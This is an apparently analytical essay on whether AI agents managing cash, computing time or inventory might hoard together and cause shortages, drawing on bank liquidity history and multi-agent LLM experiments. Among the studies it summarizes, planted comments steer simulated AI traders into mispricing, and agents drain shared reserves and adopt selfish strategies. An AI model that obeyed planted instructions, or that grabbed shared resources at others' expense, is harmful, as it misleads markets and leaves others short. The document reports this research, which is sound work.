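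Fear of default probably explains lenders' behavior in the weeks after Lehman's failure better than precaution does. The evidence for precaution is stronger in the first months of the crisis, especially in Britain, but even there distrust may have been much of the cause. Researchers have hardly tested whether banks withheld loans to profit from others' distress.

### Telling the three causes apart

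The same signs can help identify the cause of a shortage in any market where holders of a resource stop lending or selling it.

| Sign | Precaution | Fear of default | Waiting to profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds more | Those with uncertain needs or poor access to loans | Those with spare supply, whatever their own needs | Those with spare supply who can make use of what they buy |
| Loans against safe collateral | Fall, especially longer ones | Continue | Fall, especially longer ones |
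| Good borrowers | Lenders turn them away with the rest | Can borrow if lenders recognize them, and otherwise leave when the rate gets too high | Lenders turn them away if they have valuable assets and no alternative |
| Cheap purchases afterwards | Few, because holders keep the supply for themselves | No particular pattern | Those who held back do the buying |

None of these signs is enough by itself. A fall in secured lending may only mean that borrowers want to borrow less. Copeland and Martin find in *Repo over the Financial Crisis* that repos backed by US Treasury securities account for a large share of the fall in repo lending. Lenders had little reason to fear losses on such safe collateral. But much of the fall came from securities dealers' own Treasury trading, so it isn't clear evidence of hoarding either.

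It is also hard to learn whether lenders turn good borrowers away, because records of completed loans leave out refusals, and a sound bank that did not borrow may have found the rate too high. *Liquidity Risk and Funding Cost* helps by studying a European market where lenders don't know who is borrowing and a central clearing house stands between the two sides. If some borrowers regularly pay more there, their own need for cash is a more likely reason than lenders' opinion of them.

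Cheap purchases are the most visible sign but also the most easily misread, because a cautious bank that turns out not to need its buffer may also buy a bargain. A purchase is stronger evidence if the buyer had earlier refused to lend to the seller against good collateral.

Payment in advance protects a seller of computing time from default, just as safe collateral protects a lender. If an AI agent won't sell spare server time even to a customer who pays in advance, it can't be refusing because of default risk, so it is either keeping the time for its own future needs or waiting for a better price.

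## Whether AI agents would be cautious at the same time

Cautious AI agents would cause a shortage only if they kept buffers and raised them at about the same time. Researchers have directly tested whether agents keep buffers, though on a small scale. The evidence on whether agents would raise them at the same time comes mostly from other tasks, such as answering exam questions or trading shares.

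### One agent with ten dollars

In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked o3, a large language model that reasons before it answers, to act as a bank's cash manager. The bank had $10 to spend and two payments of $1 waiting, and an urgent payment of $10 might arrive in the next period. In all ten runs, the model delayed both small payments to keep the full $10 in case the urgent payment arrived.

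Aldasoro and Desai then stated the probability of the urgent payment and lowered it step by step. They did not tell the model what a late payment would cost, so its answers suggest how much more weight it gave to delaying the urgent payment than to delaying the small ones. Delaying $2 of small payments for certain, to avoid a probability $q$ of delaying the $10 urgent payment, is worthwhile only if lateness costs at least $0.2/q$ times as much per dollar for the urgent payment as for the small ones.

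| Chance of the urgent payment | Runs out of ten that delayed both small payments | How many times costlier an urgent delay must be |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 2 |
| 1% | 10 | 20 |
| 0.25% | 9 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 200 |

The model had no information showing that this payment was 20 times as urgent as others, though some payments may be. It seems to have been cautious by default. Replacing "urgent" with "important" or raising the amounts to billions of dollars made no difference.

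The model did less well when it also had to allow for incoming money. It again had $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90 percent chance of receiving $2, and a 50 percent chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next period. In nine runs out of ten it sent only the $1 payment. Aldasoro and Desai call this not fully optimal, which understates the error, because sending the $2 payment instead would have delayed one dollar less and given the same protection. In either case, the bank could make the urgent payment only if the incoming $2 arrived.

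In another scenario, the model usually kept no buffer. It had to choose how much cash to set aside, at a cost of 1.5 percent, with a $5 payment waiting and an urgent $10 payment likely to follow. It had a 99 percent chance of receiving $5 in each of two periods. In eight runs out of ten it set aside $5, which is enough only if both receipts arrive. The bank then had about a 1.8 percent chance of falling short, and at any ordinary borrowing rate, setting aside another $5 would have cost more than it saved. Unlike the others, this prompt stated the costs of holding cash and of paying late. An owner who states those costs may therefore get a less cautious agent, although the scenarios also differ in other ways.

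The owner's choice of software may also determine how much an agent holds in reserve before any model makes a decision. Xiang and colleagues describe two designs now in use. In one, a wallet holds a full reserve for each agent. In the other, the agent keeps its whole balance in tokens that earn a return.

Aldasoro and Desai repeated key scenarios with GPT-5, a later model, and got consistent results. They nonetheless now describe their results more carefully. In the working paper they wrote that the agent "closely replicates" prudent cash management, but in the journal version they call its recommendations "broadly consistent" with common practice. They want people to stay in charge of important decisions, and they suggest starting with payments that are not urgent, keeping audit logs and having a fallback procedure. In one test, the agent asked for human help when a client who usually sent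 $1 million to $5 million ordered several transfers of $50 million.

The analysis so far covers a single agent weighing its own costs. Suppose ten banks in a circle each have $10 and owe $2 to the next. If they all pay, each sends $2, receives $2 and still has $10. If they all wait, as the model implies they should, each also has $10, so waiting has protected nobody, and $20 of payments are late. Still, a bank that pays while the bank that owes it money waits is left with $8, so each has a reason to wait if it expects the others to.

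Aldasoro and Desai treat getting the same answer in all ten runs as a sign of reliability. That is reasonable for one bank, but if ten banks in the same position used the agent, all ten would delay their payments. In a policy brief, Aldasoro and Desai recommend running simulations with several agents before anyone uses such systems across a whole payment network.

### Fifteen copies of one depositor

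Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) ran similar simulations in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, with depositors and lenders instead of cash managers. In their bank-run game, fifteen depositors decided over twelve rounds whether to withdraw. Once the bank had spent its cash, it had to sell assets at a discount, so enough withdrawals could ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. The depositors in each game were all copies of one model, could not communicate, and saw the bank's finances one round late.

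Seven models played five games each, and the bank failed in 77 percent of them. In another game, eight lenders decided in turn whether to renew their loans to a borrower. The borrower defaulted in 83 percent of games, nearly always before its first assets had paid out.

Results varied widely around these averages. Four of the seven models brought down the bank in every game, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek saved it every time but never saved the borrower. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet lost the bank in all five games but saved the borrower in three. An owner therefore could not safely conclude from one test that a model is generally cautious or relaxed.

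The runs are weaker evidence of hoarding than the failure rates suggest. The depositors had reason to fear that the bank would fail, so withdrawing was closer to avoiding counterparty risk than to saving for an unexpected need. Fu and colleagues also chose settings in which failure was a real possibility. No game mixed different models, so the results cannot show whether the depositors' similarity made the runs worse.

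Prompts can also encourage defensive behavior. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), a separate simulation, tells the model that it is playing a depositor "during a possible bank run" and that its deposits exceed the insurance limit. Many people would withdraw on reading that. Every depositor also gets the same description of the bank's finances, so some of the agreement among them may come from the prompt rather than the model.

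### Four reasons agents might act alike

Agents may become cautious at the same time because they run on the same model, their models had similar training, they read the same data, or their owners gave them the same instruction. An owner who switches to another company's model removes only the first of these causes.

Copies of one model make very similar mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had agents forecast the answers to 50 questions and found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents on the same model. With $n$ agents and an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent forecasters that would be equally useful is

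$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten copies of a model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten different models are equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more would never raise the equivalent number above 2.5. The same arithmetic limits the benefit of sharing a reserve when agents' needs rise together.

Models from different companies tend to make the same errors, which suggests that their training is similar. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked at random. On another set of questions, given to 349 models, pairs agreed on 42 percent of shared errors, against 13 percent by chance. Two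 models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports starker results on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84 percent of questions, fewer than the best single model, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98 percent.

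Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are tempting and people would probably cluster on them too. For *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models and about 300 people to name a city, a color, a flower and so on. Two people gave the same answer 14 percent of the time, two different models 37 percent, and two copies of one model 58 percent. So models resemble one another more than people do, at least when nothing depends on the answer.

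None of these tasks involves holding a reserve. Trading is somewhat closer. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 market situations and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. What remained was still correlated between models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because there were only seven models and each appears in six of the 21 pairs. But it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found about accuracy, and it suggests that models may behave more alike as they improve.

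*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that agents in simulations tend to raise or lower risk together, but it does not separate the possible causes.

A shared data feed can help or do harm, depending on its accuracy. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as their share grew. They then added eight comments per round, each claiming that the traders' estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with only random traders. The comments also told traders to use the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured whether the traders followed instructions. A false report that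 a big lender had failed might have a similar effect on cash managers, but Ross and colleagues did not test that.

Shared instructions are the least studied of the four influences on buffers, and they could be the strongest. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, copies of a model agreed 72 percent of the time when the prompt rewarded matching answers and 27 percent when it rewarded different ones. Changing a few sentences in the prompt affected their behavior more than switching models did. Two unrelated models that both obey an instruction never to run out will both hold large buffers. Agents can share an instruction even if their owners think differently, because companies that buy the same treasury software may all keep its default settings.

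### What financial authorities warn of

In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) list correlated agent behavior among the risks to payment systems and attribute it to similar models and shared objectives. They argue that if many agents time their payments the same way, banks could need more cash during the day and some payments could be late or fail. They also cite a 2022 Bank of England paper for the concern that herding becomes more likely as firms adopt the same algorithms. Ross and colleagues cite a similar concern from a December 2025 report by an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system.

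Davidovic and Tourpe base these warnings on analogies with automated trading and existing payments between banks, and they stress that companies have only begun to use AI agents for payments. The experiments cover only parts of the chain that Davidovic and Tourpe describe, and no one has measured how far the cash holdings of working AI agents rise and fall together.

Davidovic and Tourpe also point out a drawback of human oversight. If agents plan their payments as a connected whole, a payment that waits for a person's approval can leave someone else short of cash. An alarm that made thousands of agents seek their owners' approval at once could cause the delays the owners were trying to avoid.

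### The same agent with different balances

Copies of one model do not have to take the same action. Suppose the 100 agents from the earlier example hold the whole supply of 1,500 units, with fifty holding 20 units each and fifty holding 10. As long as they expect to find a lender nine times in ten, each aims to hold 13.8 units. The richer agents can lend about 310 units in total, and the poorer ones need to borrow only about 190 to reach that level.

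Now a rumor convinces all of them that they will soon be unable to borrow, and each wants 17 units. The richer agents will lend only about 150 units in total, while the poorer ones want to borrow about 350. An observer would see half the agents lending and half borrowing, both before and after the rumor. Yet the group is short by about 200 units, as it would be if every agent had started with 15. Unequal starting balances change who lends to whom, but they do not reduce the total that the agents want to hold.

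Agents with different information are less likely to be cautious at the same time. Each agent that believes the rumor wants about 3 more units, and the group had 116 units to spare, so the total exceeds the supply only if about 37 or more of the 100 agents believe it. The number of believers might easily stay below that if agents can check the rumor against their own records, such as a credit line that still works. But caution can spread to agents that don't believe the rumor, so fewer believers could be enough to cause a shortage.

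Different balances can still help by spreading agents' reactions over time. Ross and colleagues attribute much of the common behavior in their market to all traders starting with the same portfolio and so running out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real owners start with different balances, so their agents would reach their limits on different days.

Some researchers argue that users of the same algorithm will choose differently when making the same choice would leave them worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that all use the same program to rank compounds. Only one company can patent the top compound, so the others do better to look further down the list. In a cash shortage the incentive is the opposite, because agents have more reason to hold back cash when others do.

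Market forces might also break up an initial agreement. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI shippers agreed to an extreme degree on the first day. Prices, capacities and ratings then responded to what the shippers did, and whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions. This is encouraging for markets that have time to adjust, but a company that cannot borrow on payday may not be able to wait.

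Identical agents might even hoard less than a mixed group. In the circle of ten banks, an agent that knew the others were copies of itself in the same position could conclude that they would do whatever it did. It would then be choosing between everyone paying and everyone waiting, and it would pay. This reasoning is fragile because an agent that expects its copies to wait should also wait. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that they were playing against an identical copy, which changed what the models wrote about the other player but had little effect on their answers. The models' task was to name a city, which is very different from managing cash, so the idea remains largely untested.

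It would be more practical to have agents randomize. If each of the 100 agents reacted to the rumor with a probability of one in four, about 25 would react, and the chance of 37 or more doing so would be less than 1 percent. Language models randomize poorly on their own. When Ballestero and colleagues raised the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, the models agreed less often, but people were still better at giving different answers. Davidovic and Tourpe note that financial firms usually set the temperature very low to keep a system predictable, and in the experiment lower temperatures made copies agree more.

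An ordinary random number generator outside the model would avoid this weakness, but it would not give owners a reason to use one. An agent that ignores a true warning because of a random draw leaves its own company exposed, while most of the benefit goes to others, so each owner would prefer that only the other agents randomized.

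## Experiments with AI agents sharing a limited supply

An agent's caution hurts other agents only if they share a supply. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) began a line of experiments in which groups of language models manage a shared supply. In one version of its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month every agent chooses its catch, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. GPT-4o, the best of fifteen models, kept the resource going for a full year in 53 percent of runs. Many of the others used it up in the first month.

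These agents had no later use for what they took, so GovSim measures overuse rather than hoarding. Most later experiments have the same limitation, but they can still show whether agents take account of a supply they all depend on, and whether groups of similar agents do worse than mixed groups.

### A shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests four copies of one model that share an electricity reserve, which can hold 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts half full. Each agent has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. It can save the surplus in its own battery or add it to the reserve, switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand, and request energy from the reserve. An agent that saves its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four together need 11 kWh from the reserve. If they request more than the reserve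 contains, each gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price.

The reserve refills each day by $rS(1-S/K)$, where $S$ is its level, $K$ its capacity and $r$ the speed of renewal. The refill is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and it peaks at $rK/4$ when the reserve is half full. The ratio of demand to renewal compares the agents' need with this peak:

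$$\rho = \frac{11}{rK/4}.$$

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues produced ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 by changing only $r$. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve can regain at most 9.17 kWh a day, so the agents cannot meet all their demand for long.

To measure depletion, they used the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the half-full level over the $T = 24$ rounds of a run:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\max(0,\;K_t/2 - S_t)}{K_t/2}.$$

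Here $S_t$ is the level at the end of night $t$, and $K_t$ is the capacity, which heavy use slowly reduces. A reserve that is half full at the end of twelve nights and empty at the end of the other twelve has a gap of 0.5.

Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity service going, limit its purchases from the grid, and keep useful charge in its battery. The instructions included a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no request to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what others had taken, and they did not know how long the run would last. Three models each played ten runs in each of six conditions, for a total of 180 runs.

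| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Ratio 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| Ratio 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| Ratio 1.2, more reasoning effort | 0.463 | 0.102 | 0.581 |
| Ratio 1.2, faster renewal and higher demand | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 |

All three models sustained the reserve when their need was at or below the peak refill, and depleted it when their need was higher. At a need-to-refill ratio of 1.2 with low reasoning effort, 29 of the 30 runs emptied the reserve, with each model's average falling between rounds 14 and 20. An empty reserve refills only if agents contribute to it, and the agents did not restore it.

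A planner who chose one rule for all four agents could have kept the gap at zero with small cuts. At a ratio of 1.2, the agents need 1.83 kWh a day more than the peak refill, so each would have had to switch off less than half a kWh of the 3 kWh it could do without.

Over 24 rounds, however, this restraint would not have saved much. Switching off 1.83 kWh a day comes to about 44 kWh. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues count each kWh of lost flexible demand as half a kWh bought from the grid, so the sacrifice equals about 22 kWh of grid power. In an average run, GPT's agents bought about 17 kWh from the grid, Grok's 28 and Gemini's 40. Most of the harm would come after the experiment ended, when an empty reserve would mean buying 11 kWh a day. The agents had no good reason to ignore this later harm, because they did not know the end was near.

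Greater reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap by more than three quarters but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok. Gemini's improvement suggests that a small model can do much better on this task if it reasons for longer, though this may not hold for other models.

### Impatience or caution

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what four rational agents would do if each valued only its own service. The result depends on the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. At 0.95, service ten rounds ahead counts for about 60 percent as much as service now, and the agents preserve the reserve because they will need it themselves. At 0.90, it counts for about 35 percent as much, and the agents run the reserve down, with a gap of 0.582 at a ratio of 1.2.

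In the main experiment, the language models' gaps match those of selfish agents with factors of about 0.90 to 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore describe the models as behaving like impatient optimizers. They do not claim to have measured how the models value the future, and they accept that planning poorly or misunderstanding the refill could produce the same pattern.

The comparison fits the condition with faster renewal less well. Selfish agents with a factor of 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.193 there, while the models' gaps were 0.63 or more. Faster renewal rewards restraint sooner, so agents with constant impatience should have done better than before, but the models did worse. A poor understanding of how the reserve refills seems the more natural explanation.

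Neither explanation resembles excess caution. These agents protected their immediate service and later ran short, whereas a cautious agent would have given something up early to be safer. An agent might have taken more because it expected the others to drain the reserve anyway, but that would be distrust of the others rather than preparation for its own needs.

The rules also left the agents little room to hoard. An agent had to use up its own battery before drawing on the reserve, and it could request only what it still needed that night. Even an agent that saved its whole surplus and switched off all its flexible demand could carry over at most 3 kWh from one night to the next. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report how much energy the agents stored privately, which would be the nearest measure of hoarding. But over the first twelve rounds Gemini's agents requested about 13.6 kWh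 a night. They would have needed only 11 kWh if they had saved their whole surplus, so they seem to have stored less than they could have.

### Whether similar agents do worse

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that diversity among agents makes outcomes worse when a resource is scarce, though this conclusion depends heavily on which groups are compared. If mixed groups did as badly as groups of identical models, there would be less reason to worry about many copies of one model in particular.

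In Johnson's main experiment, seven agents compete for a resource, such as a set of charging stations, that can serve between one and six of them at a time. In each round, an agent either requests access or holds back, and too many requests overload the resource. Most of the agents use a small language model to predict the next round's demand from recent demand. These models have at most 410 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind today's assistants.

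Johnson compared five kinds of group. In the simplest, agents flip independent coins, weighted so that average demand equals capacity. In the second, identical agents learn from their wins and losses. The other three combine six different models, first without learning, then with learning, and finally with learning and a rule that lets agents join others of similar disposition.

When the resource could serve fewer than half the agents, the coin flippers overloaded it least and the identical learners most, with the mixed groups in between. By the binomial formula, coin flippers overload a resource with room for only one agent in about 26 percent of rounds. At that capacity, the mixed group that learned and formed factions overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds.

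Johnson's finding that diversity increases overload therefore holds only when the mixed group is compared with the coin flippers. Johnson labels the coin flippers identical models, but no language model influences their choices, and the odds of their coin flips already reflect the capacity. Among agents that learn, the mixed group overloaded a scarce resource less often than the identical group. This comparison is more relevant to hoarding, where the worry is about agents that react to the same events. It supports the view that similarity is dangerous, but only weakly, because Johnson calculated the results for both identical groups from formulas instead of running copies of a model.

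Learning was most harmful when the agents were identical, because all seven could come to favor the same action. When mixed agents could form factions, they usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither. Fewer of them therefore requested access at once, and in one setting where supply was scarce, the overload rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

When capacity was plentiful, the mixed groups that learned almost never overloaded the resource. But in the version with factions, only three or four agents requested access even when there was room for more. A low overload rate can therefore hide idle capacity, which is the most important thing to measure in a study of hoarding.

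Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with commercial models in groups of three or four in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. They argue that agents can safely share a policy if each randomizes independently, and that the danger arises when agents reason similarly about the same history. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4-turbo overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 percent, while agents deciding by coin flip would overload it in 31 percent.

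The figure for larger models implies that the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds, because an overload in this game takes at least three requests. Yet Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their large-model groups of four into a category whose 42 members contributed to overloads in only 21 percent of rounds on average. The two results cannot both be right if they describe the same runs. The comparison between larger and smaller models also mixes models with different personalities and settings, so it is weak evidence that more capable models do worse.

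The personalities had a larger effect. In 25 percent of rounds, groups of three cautious agents overloaded a resource that had room for one, about as often as coin flippers would. Groups of optimists did so in 89 percent. Caution helped because Mori and Johnson told the cautious agents to avoid crowds, so they asked for less. Agents that fear running out ask for more, so an instruction to be careful could ease a shortage or cause one, depending on which danger the agent has in mind.

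Giving agents different titles may not stop them from making the same choice. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model collected colored balls without communicating, and a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With randomness switched off, the agents failed in every episode, even when one was titled leader and the other follower. Asking each agent to predict what the other would do helped, but when the task was to divide the balls, the predictions were right only about 30 percent of the time.

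Copies of a model are therefore less likely to avoid a cash shortage just by reasoning about one another, since some would again need to lend while others borrow. Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out a division of the whole task and then take the part that matched its title. Across their tests of this kind, this raised the success rate from 71 percent with prediction to nearly 100 percent. A fixed title helps agents divide the work, but it does not give an owner a reason to accept the worse part.

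### Larger groups and selfish instructions

The simulations so far involve small groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents by having models write their strategies in advance. The prompt asked for either a selfish strategy or one that served the group. Each model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program. Three models produced 9,216 programs for three games.

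In one game, the agents share a resource that regrows, and each chooses between restrained and intensive use. In another, they decide whether to contribute to a common fund, and in the last, enough members must pay to avert a disaster. Each game has 20 rounds. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who were earning more.

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Selfish users in groups of 64 |
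|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 81% |
| Common fund | 65% | 4% | 89% |
| Averting a disaster | 57% | 23% | 91% |

Welfare here is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Cooperation survived better in small groups, probably because some of them happened to consist entirely of cooperative agents and did so well that others copied them. A group of 64 hardly ever consists entirely of cooperative agents by chance.

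Prompts to serve the group did not always lead to good outcomes in large groups either. In the shared-resource game, 64 of Gemini's strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare, even though all of them came from such prompts.

Agents in these games cannot store anything, and a selfish agent is not necessarily a cautious one, but owners might come to choose large buffers in a similar way. A company whose agent ran short can see that companies with larger buffers did not, and it may copy them without noticing how this affects everyone else. The simulation assumes that users can compare payoffs and switch freely, so it indicates where imitation might lead but not how quickly.

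### Agents that can save

Two other experiments let agents keep what they acquire. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models spend energy on every word they generate and earn it by answering questions correctly. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

When each agent was prompted to maximize its own energy, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds and gained more energy than they used. The two larger ones shut down in every run and received no donations. When the goal was to maximize the group's total energy, one of the small models used 29 percent of its turns for donations and itself shut down in two of the five runs.

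Selfishness could explain the apparent hoarding in the first result, where some agents had energy to spare while others had none. An agent that cares only about its own balance would refuse to donate even if it knew the future exactly. A refusal to lend at interest would have been more informative. Hansen and colleagues also halved the number of questions available, after which the agents spent less energy per round and some sat idle more often. Much of the saving came from having fewer questions to consider before choosing one, though some of the change could reflect caution.

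Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, found that some agents saved too little. In one condition, each of four agents draws from a shared stock of materials and keeps a private reserve. The reserve starts at 50 units and loses 20 in each of eight periods, and an agent whose reserve reaches zero is eliminated. To survive, an agent must take at least 13.75 units per period on average, and it may take up to 36. Reserves ran out for 22 percent of agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25 percent of those using Llama 4 Maverick and 32 percent of those using Amazon Nova Pro.

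The agents could have avoided this without harming anyone, because the simulation granted every request in full and one agent's withdrawals never affected another. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the cooperative story in the prompt and neglected their own survival. They accept that the experiment was not a real test of cooperation, since no agent could gain by making another worse off. They propose limiting requests to the available stock and letting it actually collapse.

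By contrast, Aldasoro and Desai's cash manager held back its whole balance because of a 1 percent chance of an urgent payment. A model may hold too much when the prompt describes urgent payments and too little when it describes a shared stock. If so, no single experiment can show how cautious AI agents are in general, and a test of hoarding should present the same problem in several settings.

### The experiment still missing

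None of these experiments meets all the conditions assumed in the argument about hoarding: agents can store the resource and lend it to one another, and they become less confident that they can borrow it while their needs stay the same. In supply-chain games, agents can store stock, but those competing for it usually can't lend it to one another.

An experiment could use the earlier example of 100 agents. Each agent starts with 15 units and needs about 10 a day, with needs varying independently as before. Used units return to the agents overnight in equal shares, so the total supply stays at 1,500 units. Each prompt states the costs of holding a unit and of running short. Agents can lend units for three days at any price they agree on, so a lender might need a unit before it comes back. The experimenters guarantee repayment, so fear of default can't explain hoarding.

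After 20 quiet days, agents in some groups read that a large lender in another market has stopped lending. Agents in other groups read unrelated news but face the same daily needs, so any difference in buffers between these groups comes from the news. In a third set of groups, needs become more variable but the news stays neutral. This would show how much agents enlarge their buffers when they have a good reason to.

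The wording of the prompt matters as much as the numbers. In the simulation *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, 81 percent of uninsured depositors withdrew their money, and so did 35 percent of insured depositors, who had little to gain by it. The alarming prompt may explain why the insured depositors withdrew. Agents in the proposed experiment should read only the news and their own accounts, with no mention of panics or hoarding.

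The main measurement would be the shortage that better lending could have prevented on a given day:

$$\text{avoidable shortage} = \min\Bigl(\sum_i \text{unmet need}_i,\ \sum_i \text{idle units}_i\Bigr).$$

If some agents lack 60 units while others hold 400 they did not use, lending could have prevented the whole shortage. The measure is zero if every agent runs short at once, because there are no idle units to lend. Some idle units protect their holders against the next day's needs, so the experimenters should compare the result with what a planner achieves by moving units between the agents on the same days.

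The offers that agents reject would help explain the shortage. The experimenters know the odds, so they can calculate what a spare unit is worth to its holder as protection. An agent that rejects a price far above that value is either too cautious or waiting for a better price. Its written reasons may help show which, although a model's account of its own decision isn't always reliable.

To test whether similarity among agents matters, the experimenters would run each version with copies of one model, with a mixture of models, and with copies given different instructions. If buffers rise only in the groups with identical instructions, changing the model would do little to reduce hoarding. If buffers rise in every group but agents keep lending, the agents are cautious without causing an avoidable shortage.

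With ten runs for each of the nine combinations and 40 days per run, the experiment would require 360,000 decisions, about twenty times as many as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues collected. Having models write their strategies as programs, as Willis and colleagues did, would take far fewer model calls. But a program written when there is no alarming news may not respond to such news as the model would, so the models should make each day's decisions directly in at least some runs.

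## Whether compute and inventory behave like cash

The 100 agents in the earlier examples share a resource that behaves much like money. Units keep their value overnight, agents can lend them immediately, and in the proposed experiment used units return to the group by morning. Spare parts are gone once used, so a supplier has to make more. A server that is busy this hour is free the next, but nobody can save an unused hour of server time for later.

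| | Bank reserves | Computing time | Stock of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an idle unit keep its value? | Yes, apart from lost interest | No, although the chip remains | Mostly, with storage costs and some spoilage |
| How fast can a holder hand it over? | Seconds | Minutes to weeks, depending on the contract and the job | Days or weeks |
| How fast can supply grow? | At once | Months to years | Weeks to months, up to the factory's limit |
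| Can a public body create more? | Yes | No, except by building or buying ahead of time | No, except by stockpiling ahead of time |
| Who can see holdings? | The central bank | Each provider, for its own customers | Usually only the owner |

The cost of leaving a unit idle may matter most. A bank that leaves £100 million idle for a night, when it could lend it at 5.5 percent, gives up about £15,000 and still has the £100 million. A company that leaves 1,000 rented chips idle for a day, at $5 per chip per hour, loses $120,000. Agents that pay more to hold a unit keep smaller buffers. If holding a unit cost each of the 100 agents 10 instead of 1, each would hold 13.8 units instead of 17, even if it expected never to find a lender. Together they would want 1,384 units, less than their pool of 1,500.

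A holder of computing time also risks less by lending than a holder of cash. In the cash example, an agent that lent one unit until after the next day raised its expected losses by about 1, because it might need the unit before the loan was repaid. Lending a server for the afternoon doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply if the borrower returns it on time. Cloud companies have long sold spare capacity at a discount on the condition that they can reclaim it within minutes. The comparison with banks is therefore weak for jobs that can stop and restart, such as overnight data processing. It is stronger for services that must stay online, because lenders are most likely to reclaim their servers when everyone else is busy too.

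A company can choose when to build a buffer of goods that keep well. If a hospital buys a spare pump in a quiet year, the factory makes one more and nobody goes without, but buying the same pump during a shortage may leave another hospital without one. A limit on holdings would treat both purchases alike because they add the same amount to the buffer, although only the second can do harm.

One pound of reserves is as good as any other, but computing capacity is much less interchangeable. SpaceX rents out GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. In late November 2026, Elon Musk said its rental prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). A company that needs 5,000 chips wired together can't meet that need by borrowing 50 spare chips from each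 of a hundred companies. Adding up idle chips would therefore exaggerate how much of a computing shortage better lending could prevent.

The premise that supply cannot grow in time holds better for computing than for cash. In September 2007, the Bank of England added £4.4 billion of reserves in a single operation. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that new data centers have to wait for equipment, workers and permits. Satisfying the 100 agents at their most pessimistic would take about 13 percent more supply. A central bank could provide that in a day, but for computing it would probably take months, though not necessarily many years. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million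 in 2027.

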